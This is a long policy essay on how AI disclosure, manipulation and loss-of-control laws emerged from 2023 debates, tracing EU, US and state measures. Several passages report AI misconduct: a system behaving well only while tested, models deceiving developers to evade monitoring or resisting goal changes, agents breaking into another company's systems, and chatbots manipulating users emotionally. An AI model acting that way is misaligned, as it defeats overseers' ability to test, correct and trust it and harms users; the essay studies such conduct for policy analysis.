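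California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most powerful models, places a stricter duty of truth on the companies that develop them. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or about how it manages those risks. An honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. This duty is easier to enforce than a duty on a chatbot's answers, because the statements come from people, concern one subject and can be checked against the company's records.

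### Telling people that they face a machine

The EU's main disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, they place different duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally:

- Providers must design a system so that people who interact with it know it is AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.
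- Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.
- Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Under the first rule, a customer-service bot that presents itself as an employee called Emma must now make clear that it is a program. Bing's chatbot would probably have needed no further notice, because Kevin Roose knew what he was talking to. The second rule is close to Daniel Dennett's watermark and also relies on the makers of fakes to mark them. The law requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", and leaves much to technical standards and a voluntary code.

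These rules apply according to where content comes from, whether or not it is true. A provider must mark an AI-written summary even if it is accurate, but the rules do not require a person to mark a false summary written by hand. An editor who reads a chatbot's article, misses an invented quotation and publishes it does not have to tell readers that a chatbot wrote it.

The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission and national authorities also gained most of their enforcement powers, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. It is too early to tell how well the marks survive copying and editing, or whether anybody looks for them.

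American attempts at a general label did not get as far. In June 2023 Representative Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from New York, introduced the AI Disclosure Act. It would have required all generative AI output to carry the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would have enforced the requirement. The bill was a few paragraphs long and made no exception for minor help such as spelling correction, which the EU exempts from marking. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

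Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a similar idea in the one-page framework they released in September 2023, after the hearings with Marcus, Russell and Bengio. They wanted users to have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, developers to watermark deepfakes, and companies to disclose their models' training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Although the framework remained an outline, it covers all three questions in the table more fully than most enacted American laws.

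President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), promised labels so that Americans could tell when AI had generated content. Section 4.5 told the Commerce Department to report on ways to label, detect and authenticate synthetic content, and to develop guidance. The order also started the process of making rules for the government's own publications, but it did not require private companies to label anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

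California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it is. They must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

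For users who already know that their companion is a program, the reminder to take a break matters more than the label. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and other tactics that keep people engaged, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. The law therefore does not specifically address apps that appeal to guilt when a user says goodbye.

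Krook cites growing evidence that telling people they are dealing with AI can deepen their trust in it. If so, labelling a chatbot as AI could make someone who already depends on it rely on it more.

### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act's answer to manipulation beyond labels is Article 5(1)(a), the first item on its list of forbidden practices. It has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the article into four conditions, all of which must hold:

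1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The European Commission wants a narrow reading of the forbidden practices, because they carry the highest fines.

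The ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can apply even when no person intended the manipulation. A system can fall under it if it learned such techniques from its training text, or because human raters rewarded them. This is close to Michael Klenk's idea that manipulation is carelessness about reasons, and it could apply to a chatbot that developers trained to please people. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

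The conditions exclude most of the 2023 cases that alarmed people. The false accusation against Turley was deceptive, but Eugene Volokh checked it and made no harmful decision because of it. Sydney pressed Roose to leave his wife, but he did not. The conversations with Eliza come closest to meeting the conditions because the user died, but an authority would have to show that the chatbot's agreeable replies were a manipulative technique and that they plausibly led to the death. An app that makes users feel guilty for leaving clearly uses such a technique and changes behaviour, but a few more minutes of conversation are not significant harm. Krook accepts that the Act in principle covers harm that builds up over months, but he doubts that it will prevent such harm in practice because each conversation looks insignificant.

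Under the guidelines, a generative system that incidentally "hallucinates" false information might not count as using deceptive techniques, given the state of the technology. This applies especially if the provider has warned users, has built in safeguards and does not intend the system for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The law thus separates falsehood from manipulation, much as philosophers do, and forbids a false statement only when it steers somebody into a harmful decision.

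The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the aim of the ban as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. False beliefs alone therefore do not trigger it. For example, someone who learns ten wrong dates in medieval history from a chatbot has not lost autonomy in the sense the ban covers.

*Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* criticised the draft law for leaving "manipulative" and "deceptive" undefined. It proposed a definition of deception that included misrepresenting what one knows. A confident answer about an invented newspaper article might have met that definition, but only if the answer could also cause significant harm and counted as an intentional act. The paper also called for the law to protect people's preferences, since a system may change what someone likes without ever forcing a particular decision. The final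 article defines neither term and still covers behaviour rather than preferences. The Commission supplied definitions only in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

One of the guidelines' examples of deception is an AI system that recognises when people are testing it, behaves well during the test and returns to its undesired behaviour afterwards. The earlier critique contains almost the same wording. The Commission warns that such behaviour defies human oversight and may be forbidden if it is likely to cause significant harm. The people deceived in this example are the system's overseers, so a clause about manipulation also covers some of the behaviour at issue in the separate debate about loss of control.

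### Human control

Governments' most common phrase for loss of control is vaguer than the scholars' versions. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also noted that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, might amplify disinformation, and that its ability to produce deceptive content carries unforeseen risks. The declaration commits its signatories to cooperate on research and policy but creates no legal duty for AI developers.

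Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act repeats that phrase about misuse and control word for word, crediting "international approaches". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, and this one explains what the Act means by systemic risk. Its list is unusually broad and includes concerns from all three framings: false content and disinformation, models that copy themselves, biological weapons, discrimination, and attacks on infrastructure.

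Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interrupting them with a stop button or something similar. The Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement and the accuracy duty. For the most capable models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties that already apply: to test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model from theft and attack. The article doesn't name particular risks, so a company needs to know which ones to look for.

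The EU's code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act. Most large Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

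The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is the plainest of the three fears from 2023, and the definition does not cover a society that depends on machines or a few companies that answer to nobody. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. That covers Yuval Noah Harari's fears for democracy but not the case of one lonely man in Belgium.

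False statements are not one of the four risks, although the recital mentions false content. A company therefore does not have to assess confabulation as a risk in its own right. The code does list a model's tendency to "hallucinate" and its resistance to having its goals changed among the characteristics that may give rise to systemic risks. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so widespread confabulation in medical advice could still qualify.

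President Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples was a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The others concerned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Companies developing such models had to report their training plans, security measures and test results to the government, but the order gave no official the power to stop a release. Until officials set a more detailed standard, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

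When the federal duty disappeared, states replaced part of it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of these is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

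The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so the break-in would not have qualified under that clause. It could have qualified under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That clause applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law may therefore not cover the kind of warning that could come before a worse failure.

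New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after bringing it closer to California's law, applies from 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that it gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither state's law on powerful models covers an ordinary chatbot's false answers or emotional hold on users. California addressed the emotional hold in a separate law, so the two framings led to different duties and different means of enforcement.

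Federal control of AI is still voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, developers can give the government access to the most powerful models 30 days before a planned release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not require licences or approval. The order also focuses on what a model could do to computer systems, which only partly addresses whether its developer can stop it.

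Some members of Congress want much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). None had become law by early December.

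### Why legislators avoid a general duty of truth

Researchers at Oxford have proposed a legal duty for chatbots to tell the truth, but no government has adopted one in that form. In the United States the first obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving a military medal. Four justices wrote that American tradition rejects the idea of a "Ministry of Truth", a reference to George Orwell that Russell and Blumenthal both made at the hearing in July 2023.

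The government can punish falsehoods that cause a recognised harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation. But a general duty of accuracy would also cover wrong answers that harm nobody in particular, where the legal justification is weakest. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Legislators can't rely on that decision, because companies can also invoke their users' right to receive information.

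Disclosure requirements are easier to defend in American courts than restrictions on speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let governments require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in their advertising. "This is a computer program" fits that description better than almost any statement about politics or history. In 2024 California restricted the distribution of materially deceptive election content, including deepfakes. Within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law, but he left in place a requirement to disclose that a sound recording had been altered.

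European law allows more restrictions on speech, but legislators there also prefer narrow ones. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The European Parliament and Council justified it as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression, partly because, for adults, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, not cartoons. Legislators banned these images because they are a form of sexual abuse with a victim, not because they are usually false. A rule against false history or bad medical information would protect no clear victim and have no obvious boundary.

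The second obstacle is measuring accuracy. Article 15 is workable because a high-risk system has an intended purpose, and the provider can count how often it fails at that purpose. A general chatbot answers questions about everything, so its measured accuracy depends on which questions the examiner picks and how the examiner scores unanswered ones. A law that required the highest share of correct answers would encourage guessing, while one that counted only wrong answers would favour a model that never answered.

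A label avoids these difficulties because an inspector who knows nothing about the subject of a conversation can still check whether the chatbot identified itself. Checking whether it told the truth requires deciding what is true, and on disputed questions someone must have the power to decide.

The two strongest truth duties in the table show the danger, because each comes from a government that had already decided where falsehood comes from. China requires accuracy alongside loyalty to the state. The American order treats diversity policy as the threat to accuracy, though a different administration could see that policy as a correction of bias. President Trump extended the argument in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs federal officials to challenge state AI laws that conflict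 with national policy and to identify laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs". As an example, it cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it warns might force models to give false results.

In 2023 scholars had cited chatbots' falsehoods as a reason to regulate AI companies, but the president's executive order two years later cited truth as a reason to stop states from regulating them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the laws of California and New York still stand.

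## What counts as influence on a policy agenda

It is fairly easy to check whether a law resembles what a scholar asked for. It is much harder to show that the scholar had anything to do with it, because officials hear similar ideas from companies, voters, advisers and one another. A useful first step is to ask how far an idea got. Influence has four degrees:

1. Officials notice a problem. They mention it in public, hold a hearing or meet the people it has hurt.
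2. They describe the problem in the scholar's terms, including its cause.
3. They seriously consider the scholar's remedy.
4. They write that remedy into a bill, a law or another official text.

Legislators can adopt a scholar's remedy without adopting the scholar's explanation of the problem. They may require labels on chatbots because companies and voters want them, without ever asking why a philosopher thinks impersonation is dangerous.

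### How problems and remedies meet

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why problems and proposals often develop separately. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a striking statistic. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years, whether or not anyone is asking for them. Elections and changes in public mood affect what is politically possible. A proposal has its best chance during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide.

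On this account, a scholar can influence the agenda without inventing anything, since an essay may persuade officials to take up a remedy that specialists have recommended for years. Kingdon also warned that the search for an idea's origin seldom ends, because everyone seems to have got it from someone else.

Deborah Stone, another political scientist, argued in a 1989 article that a bad situation becomes a political problem when people blame it on human action instead of accident or fate. She called such explanations causal stories. They also assign responsibility, whether the harm was deliberate or an unintended result of people's choices. Calling ChatGPT's false accusation a glitch treats it as an accident, whereas Gary Marcus blamed companies when he told senators that they had released unreliable products too soon. An official who repeats a scholar's phrase but blames somebody else has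 therefore not accepted the scholar's explanation.

### Four tests

Dates can rule out a scholar as the source of an idea if policymakers had the idea first, but they cannot prove that the scholar was the source. A scholar who was not the source may still have influenced the policy later. Legislators often work on a bill for years, and an essay may persuade them to keep a clause they were about to drop.

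Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual, because a phrase like "counterfeit people" has very few possible sources, while "control" could have come from anyone. Computers can help find copied text. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, measured similarities between bills to trace how far legislators had adopted model legislation, which advocates write for them. But a match does not show why legislators used the same words. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share and adjust the wording of bills. Two states' bills could match because their sponsors belong to this chat, even if neither sponsor has read the scholar in question.

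Drafters sometimes name their influences, but they often name too many for the list to be useful. The Senate AI Working Group thanked more than 150 experts from companies, universities, labour unions and civil rights organisations for taking part in its forums on AI. Politicians also have reasons to name respectable influences. State legislators told Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues (2015), in *Hearing from all sides*, that they valued credible, unbiased information and data in testimony, but few would have admitted it if they preferred a moving story.

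The final test is whether something else, such as a news event, another expert or company lobbying, could explain the outcome equally well. This test is most informative when a scholar and the companies want opposite things, because lobbying against a rule cannot explain why legislators adopted it. But much lobbying happens out of sight. The legislators in the group chat also tell each other about pressure from industry, and Axios reports that political committees that favour lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who support tougher rules.

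### Dennett's call for disclosure

The dates of the European Union's drafts bear on Daniel Dennett's essay, on the Belgian scholars' letter and on the pause letter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| June 2022 | A leading member of the European Parliament proposes a reference to "purposefully manipulative techniques" |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its position |
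| February 2023 | Members of the European Parliament negotiate over drafts on manipulation and human-like text |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 28 March 2023 | *La Libre* reports the Belgian death |
| 31 March 2023 | The Belgian scholars publish their letter |
| 17 April 2023 | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the pause letter |
| 27 April 2023 | The Parliament's political groups reach a provisional deal |
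| 16 May 2023 | Dennett publishes his essay; Marcus testifies to the US Senate |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position |

Dennett cannot have originated the idea that the law should make chatbots identify themselves, because California passed such a law in 2018. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Commission's 2021 draft went further in one respect by covering chatbots whatever their purpose. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, February 2023) describes how the draft put chatbots in a "limited risk" category with transparency duties.

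Some European legislators had also considered a stronger measure than disclosure. On 6 February 2023, the two members leading the Parliament's negotiations circulated a list of high-risk uses that, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments To AI Act*, included AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing. The list circulated more than a week before Kevin Roose's conversation with Sydney and three months before Dennett's essay. The final Act does not contain this category, so the Parliament's early draft was closer to Dennett's view on this point than the Act is.

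Going by the dates, the only real possibility of influence is the final Act's requirement for machine-readable marks on synthetic content, which resemble Dennett's watermark. The Commission's draft did not include this requirement, and negotiators added it after his essay appeared. But they had plenty of other sources for the idea, including the pause letter and the 2021 paper that Emily Bender co-wrote. In July 2023 seven AI companies also promised the White House that they would develop watermarks.

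Companies were also asking for disclosure when Dennett published. That same day, IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate that "no person anywhere should be tricked into interacting with an AI system" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that people need to know whether they are talking to an AI. Because IBM and OpenAI wanted the same rule as Dennett, its adoption is weak evidence that he influenced policy.

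Dennett's wording is easier to trace than his remedy, since Marcus and Yoshua Bengio both used similar words when they testified to the Senate. But this shows at most that Dennett influenced people who advised officials.

### The Belgian scholars' letter

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, responded to the death of the man who had confided in the chatbot Eliza. La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023) reports that he set up a working group to analyse the draft AI Act and propose "essential adaptations". He wanted the Act to treat certain AI applications as riskier, and he wanted to educate and protect users better.

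This is clear evidence that an official, Michel, noticed the problem and considered remedies, but the scholars probably did not bring it to his attention. He had spoken with the family the week before, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*, so he had heard about the case before *La Libre* reported it and the scholars published their letter.

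The scholars may still have influenced what Michel proposed. Mieke De Ketelaere, one of the five authors, also wanted the EU to put chatbots in a higher risk category. But anyone familiar with the draft Act, which is organised by levels of risk, could have thought of this independently. Like the scholars, Michel did not treat the death as an accident of technology. But he blamed "content publishers", while De Ketelaere criticised developers for not testing chatbots before release.

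In the European Parliament, the most obvious match is the ban on manipulation, whose history began well before the death. Cohen notes that civil society groups, academics, public authorities and citizens had repeatedly raised manipulation in public consultations before the Commission published its draft. Their examples included price discrimination and threats to democracy. The Commission responded with bans on subliminal techniques and on exploiting groups vulnerable because of age or disability. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) recounts the Commission's own example, which was unrelated to chatbots: an inaudible sound in a truck driver's cabin that would push the driver to stay on the road longer than is safe.

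Legislators had widened the ban well before the Belgian case. In an amendment of 13 June 2022, Dragoş Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, proposed adding "purposefully manipulative techniques" to the recital that explains the ban (Parltrack, *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*). In February, Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *AI Act* that margin notes in a newer draft promised more detail on psychological manipulation and how it relates to advertising.

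The Belgian scholars mainly argued that people respond emotionally to a chatbot even when they know what it is, so labels are not enough. Bermúdez and colleagues quote a recital in the Council's position that covers influence people are not conscious of "or even if aware not able to control or resist". The Council's version of the ban also applied to techniques that distorted behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. National governments had therefore accepted much of the scholars' reasoning in the text of their position in December 2022.

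The decisions that followed the letter did not clearly match what the scholars had asked for. According to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, members of the Parliament argued about the word "purposeful" in April because intention might be hard to prove. They kept the word so as not to "cast the net too wide", although the scholars had asked for stronger safeguards. The Act as adopted does not generally treat chatbots as high-risk. It does include a duty on AI literacy, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises as a duty on companies to train their staff and others who operate their systems, but the scholars had wanted campaigns for the public.

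The Parliament's position of June 2023 referred to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but the words "or deceptive" do not appear in Tudorache's amendment. If successive drafts showed that legislators added them in April, the letter would be a possible cause. So would Sydney, deepfakes and ChatGPT's fabrications, and choosing among them would require a drafter's own account.

Michel had another opportunity in 2024, when Belgium chaired the Council and he spoke for the Council on the Act's final approval. By then it was late to make major changes, because negotiators had settled the main points the previous December.

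The story of the death spread further than the letter. Marcus shared *La Libre*'s report on Twitter with the comment "Can we stop pretending there are no risks", according to *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit*. Seven weeks later, he quoted the chatbot's replies before the Senate. American senators therefore heard about the case from a psychologist, but they did not hear the Belgian scholars' argument that labels would fail.

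### Marcus's proposed agency

Marcus asked for an agency at a hearing where almost everybody was discussing one. The order of events in Hendrix's transcript is as follows:

- Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by suggesting that companies should test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.
- Altman, the first witness, suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability.
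- Marcus, the third witness, asked for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release.
- Senator Dick Durbin asked which existing agency could cope. Marcus replied that the United States probably needed a new cabinet-level organisation.
- Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence from a regulator, and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman answered.
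- Montgomery said that she did not think a new agency was necessary.

That day, Altman was the first to propose licences and Marcus was the first to propose a new federal body. That order is a weak basis for dividing credit between them, since both had spoken about regulation before and senators had met privately with company representatives. IBM's opposition shows that the industry was divided, but not that senators who disagreed with IBM were following Marcus.

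Comparing the two proposals in detail is more promising, because they would have covered different products. Marcus wanted a safety review before a company introduced something to "a hundred million people", and this would have covered the ordinary chatbots of 2023. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licences were not meant for what models could do at the time. He had more powerful future systems in mind, and he wanted small companies, researchers and open-source developers to be exempt. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him where to draw the line, he said that the amount of computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to look at abilities, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

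The outline that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023 partly matches each proposal. The senators wanted an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses. They looked at what a model could do rather than how many people used it, as Altman had, but they included a model that was already on the market, as Marcus had. President Biden's executive order that October used computing power as its threshold, as Altman had suggested, but researchers were also recommending that measure.

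Senators considered Marcus's remedy, and two of them put a version of it into an outline. His testimony may have helped by showing that a critic of the industry agreed with Altman, the head of OpenAI. But the same outline could plausibly have appeared if only Altman had testified. Drafts from before the hearing, or interviews with the staff who wrote the outline, would be much better evidence of his influence than the transcript.

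Marcus has a better claim to the idea of an international agency, though nobody has created one with the powers he wanted. He proposed it in *The Economist* before the hearing. When he raised it again there, Altman said he wanted to "echo support" and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

### The European response to the pause letter

The pause letter is the only one of the four cases to which legislators responded in writing. On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the AI Act, published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They cited the pause letter by name, shared some of its concerns and disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that rapid progress in AI required "significant political attention".

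This was a generous interpretation, because the letter mainly demanded a pause and the twelve did not ask for one. One of them, Tudorache, called the demand "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*. The twelve promised rules for foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to hold a global summit.

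They plainly noticed the letter, but it is less certain that the letter drew their attention to the problem. By their own account, the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had prompted them to "pause and reflect".

Their description of the danger was closer to the loss-of-control framing than to the other two. They warned of a growing gap between the development of AI and "our ability to steer it", and called on companies to maintain control over how their systems evolved. They did not mention propaganda, falsehood or chatbots that pass for people, nor did they mention extinction or nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. "Control" and "steer" are common words in AI policy, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, but they referred explicitly to the letter, so it probably had some influence on their language.

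The promised rules did become law, but their timing is evidence against the pause letter's influence. The Council had included provisions on general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, before the letter was written. Euractiv described the Parliament's deal of 27 April as confirming "previous proposals" for stricter duties on foundation models. The only significant late change on this subject required developers of generative models to respect EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, which was not the letter's subject.

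Kingdon's account fits these facts well. The rules were already in preparation, ChatGPT had created public interest, and the pause letter gave the negotiators an occasion to defend a measure they already wanted. The letter may have made the rules stricter or easier to pass. Showing that would require comparing drafts from just before and just after 22 March and asking the negotiators the reasons for any changes.

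The summit matches the request less closely. The British government hosted one at Bletchley Park in November, but the twelve had addressed their request to Brussels and Washington. Their request came first, but that does not show that the British government was responding to it.

Even if the letter had some effect, scholars from outside AI would deserve only part of the credit, because others signed it too. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post attributed the letter to Elon Musk and more than 1,000 "technology figures". A legislator who read only such reports would not have known that scholars such as Yuval Noah Harari were involved.

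### An experiment on state legislators

We can't observe what the 2023 policy agenda would have been without Dennett's essay or the pause letter. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who receives which message. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report such an experiment on American state legislators, run in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Working with them, an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices, covering every state legislator in the country.

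The email had six versions. Each contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only some background about the think tank. Each also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give two examples of the stories, one about the rivalry between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

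The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers, who had preregistered their study plan, recorded whether each office clicked on the links, signed up or attended. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories increased it by 34%. The later summary gives the figure for stories as 30%.

These are relative increases. If 100 in every 1,000 offices in the control group had responded, for example, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The researchers concluded only that stories were as effective as expert information. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices responded more in better-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

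The result suggests that Marcus could rely on incidents instead of figures at the Senate without losing the senators' attention. It also helps to explain why a single death in Belgium could move a minister within days. But the emails came from a think tank, not from a famous historian or philosopher, and a click is about the weakest sign that an office has noticed a problem. It does not show that anyone accepted a diagnosis or considered a remedy.

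Other research comes closer to measuring persuasion. In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, legislators received expert research on what policy proposals would cost. Their beliefs about the costs became more accurate and more closely related to their positions. Expert information can change what legislators think as well as what they click on. However, the cost of a proposal is a narrower question than whether chatbots are mainly a danger to truth, to people's feelings or to human control.

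Tracing an idea from a legislator's beliefs into a law requires a combination of methods. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff studied how AI becomes a partisan issue by combining a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states with four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Researchers could use a similar design to ask legislators which scholars they had read, then check whether those scholars' explanations appear in the debates and the bills.

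## Whether one framing displaced the other

In 2023, many critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement thought that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. Emily Bender and Shannon Vallor both told Congress something similar. Far fewer people asked whether talk of chatbots' false statements was drawing attention away from the risk of losing control of AI.

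### What would count as displacement

Displacement means that attention to one framing falls because attention to another rises. Complementarity means that a rise in one raises the other, and independence means that neither affects the other. All three are causal claims, so each requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about chatbot falsehoods in March 2023 and 150 in June. If they would have published 180 in June without the extinction statement, the statement displaced 30 articles, even though the total rose. If they would have published only 120, the statement added 30.

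The effect can also run in only one direction. Talk of extinction might reduce attention to falsehood, while talk of falsehood has no effect on attention to extinction. Attention to both can also rise because of something else, such as ChatGPT's release, without either affecting the other.

Researchers have mostly compared existential risk with immediate harms, which only roughly matches the contrast between loss of control and falsehood. Immediate harms include bias and job losses as well as misinformation, and people can lose control of an AI system without anybody dying.

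### The argument that extinction distracts

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial called talk of existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had made the same observation on the day the extinction statement appeared. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and his two co-authors, who work on AI, thought the greatest risks came from the people who control the technology.

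Richards and colleagues, the AI researchers who doubted that a machine could wipe out humanity suddenly, explained how the distraction would work. Their argument has three premises:

1. People and institutions have limited attention and resources.
2. Attention to existential risk comes at the expense of attention to immediate harms.
3. Policy follows attention.

If all three are true, warnings about extinction will weaken the rules on immediate harms.

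To support the first premise, Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public attention tends to focus on a few subjects. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which could also destroy humanity. Societies spend little on preventing one because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

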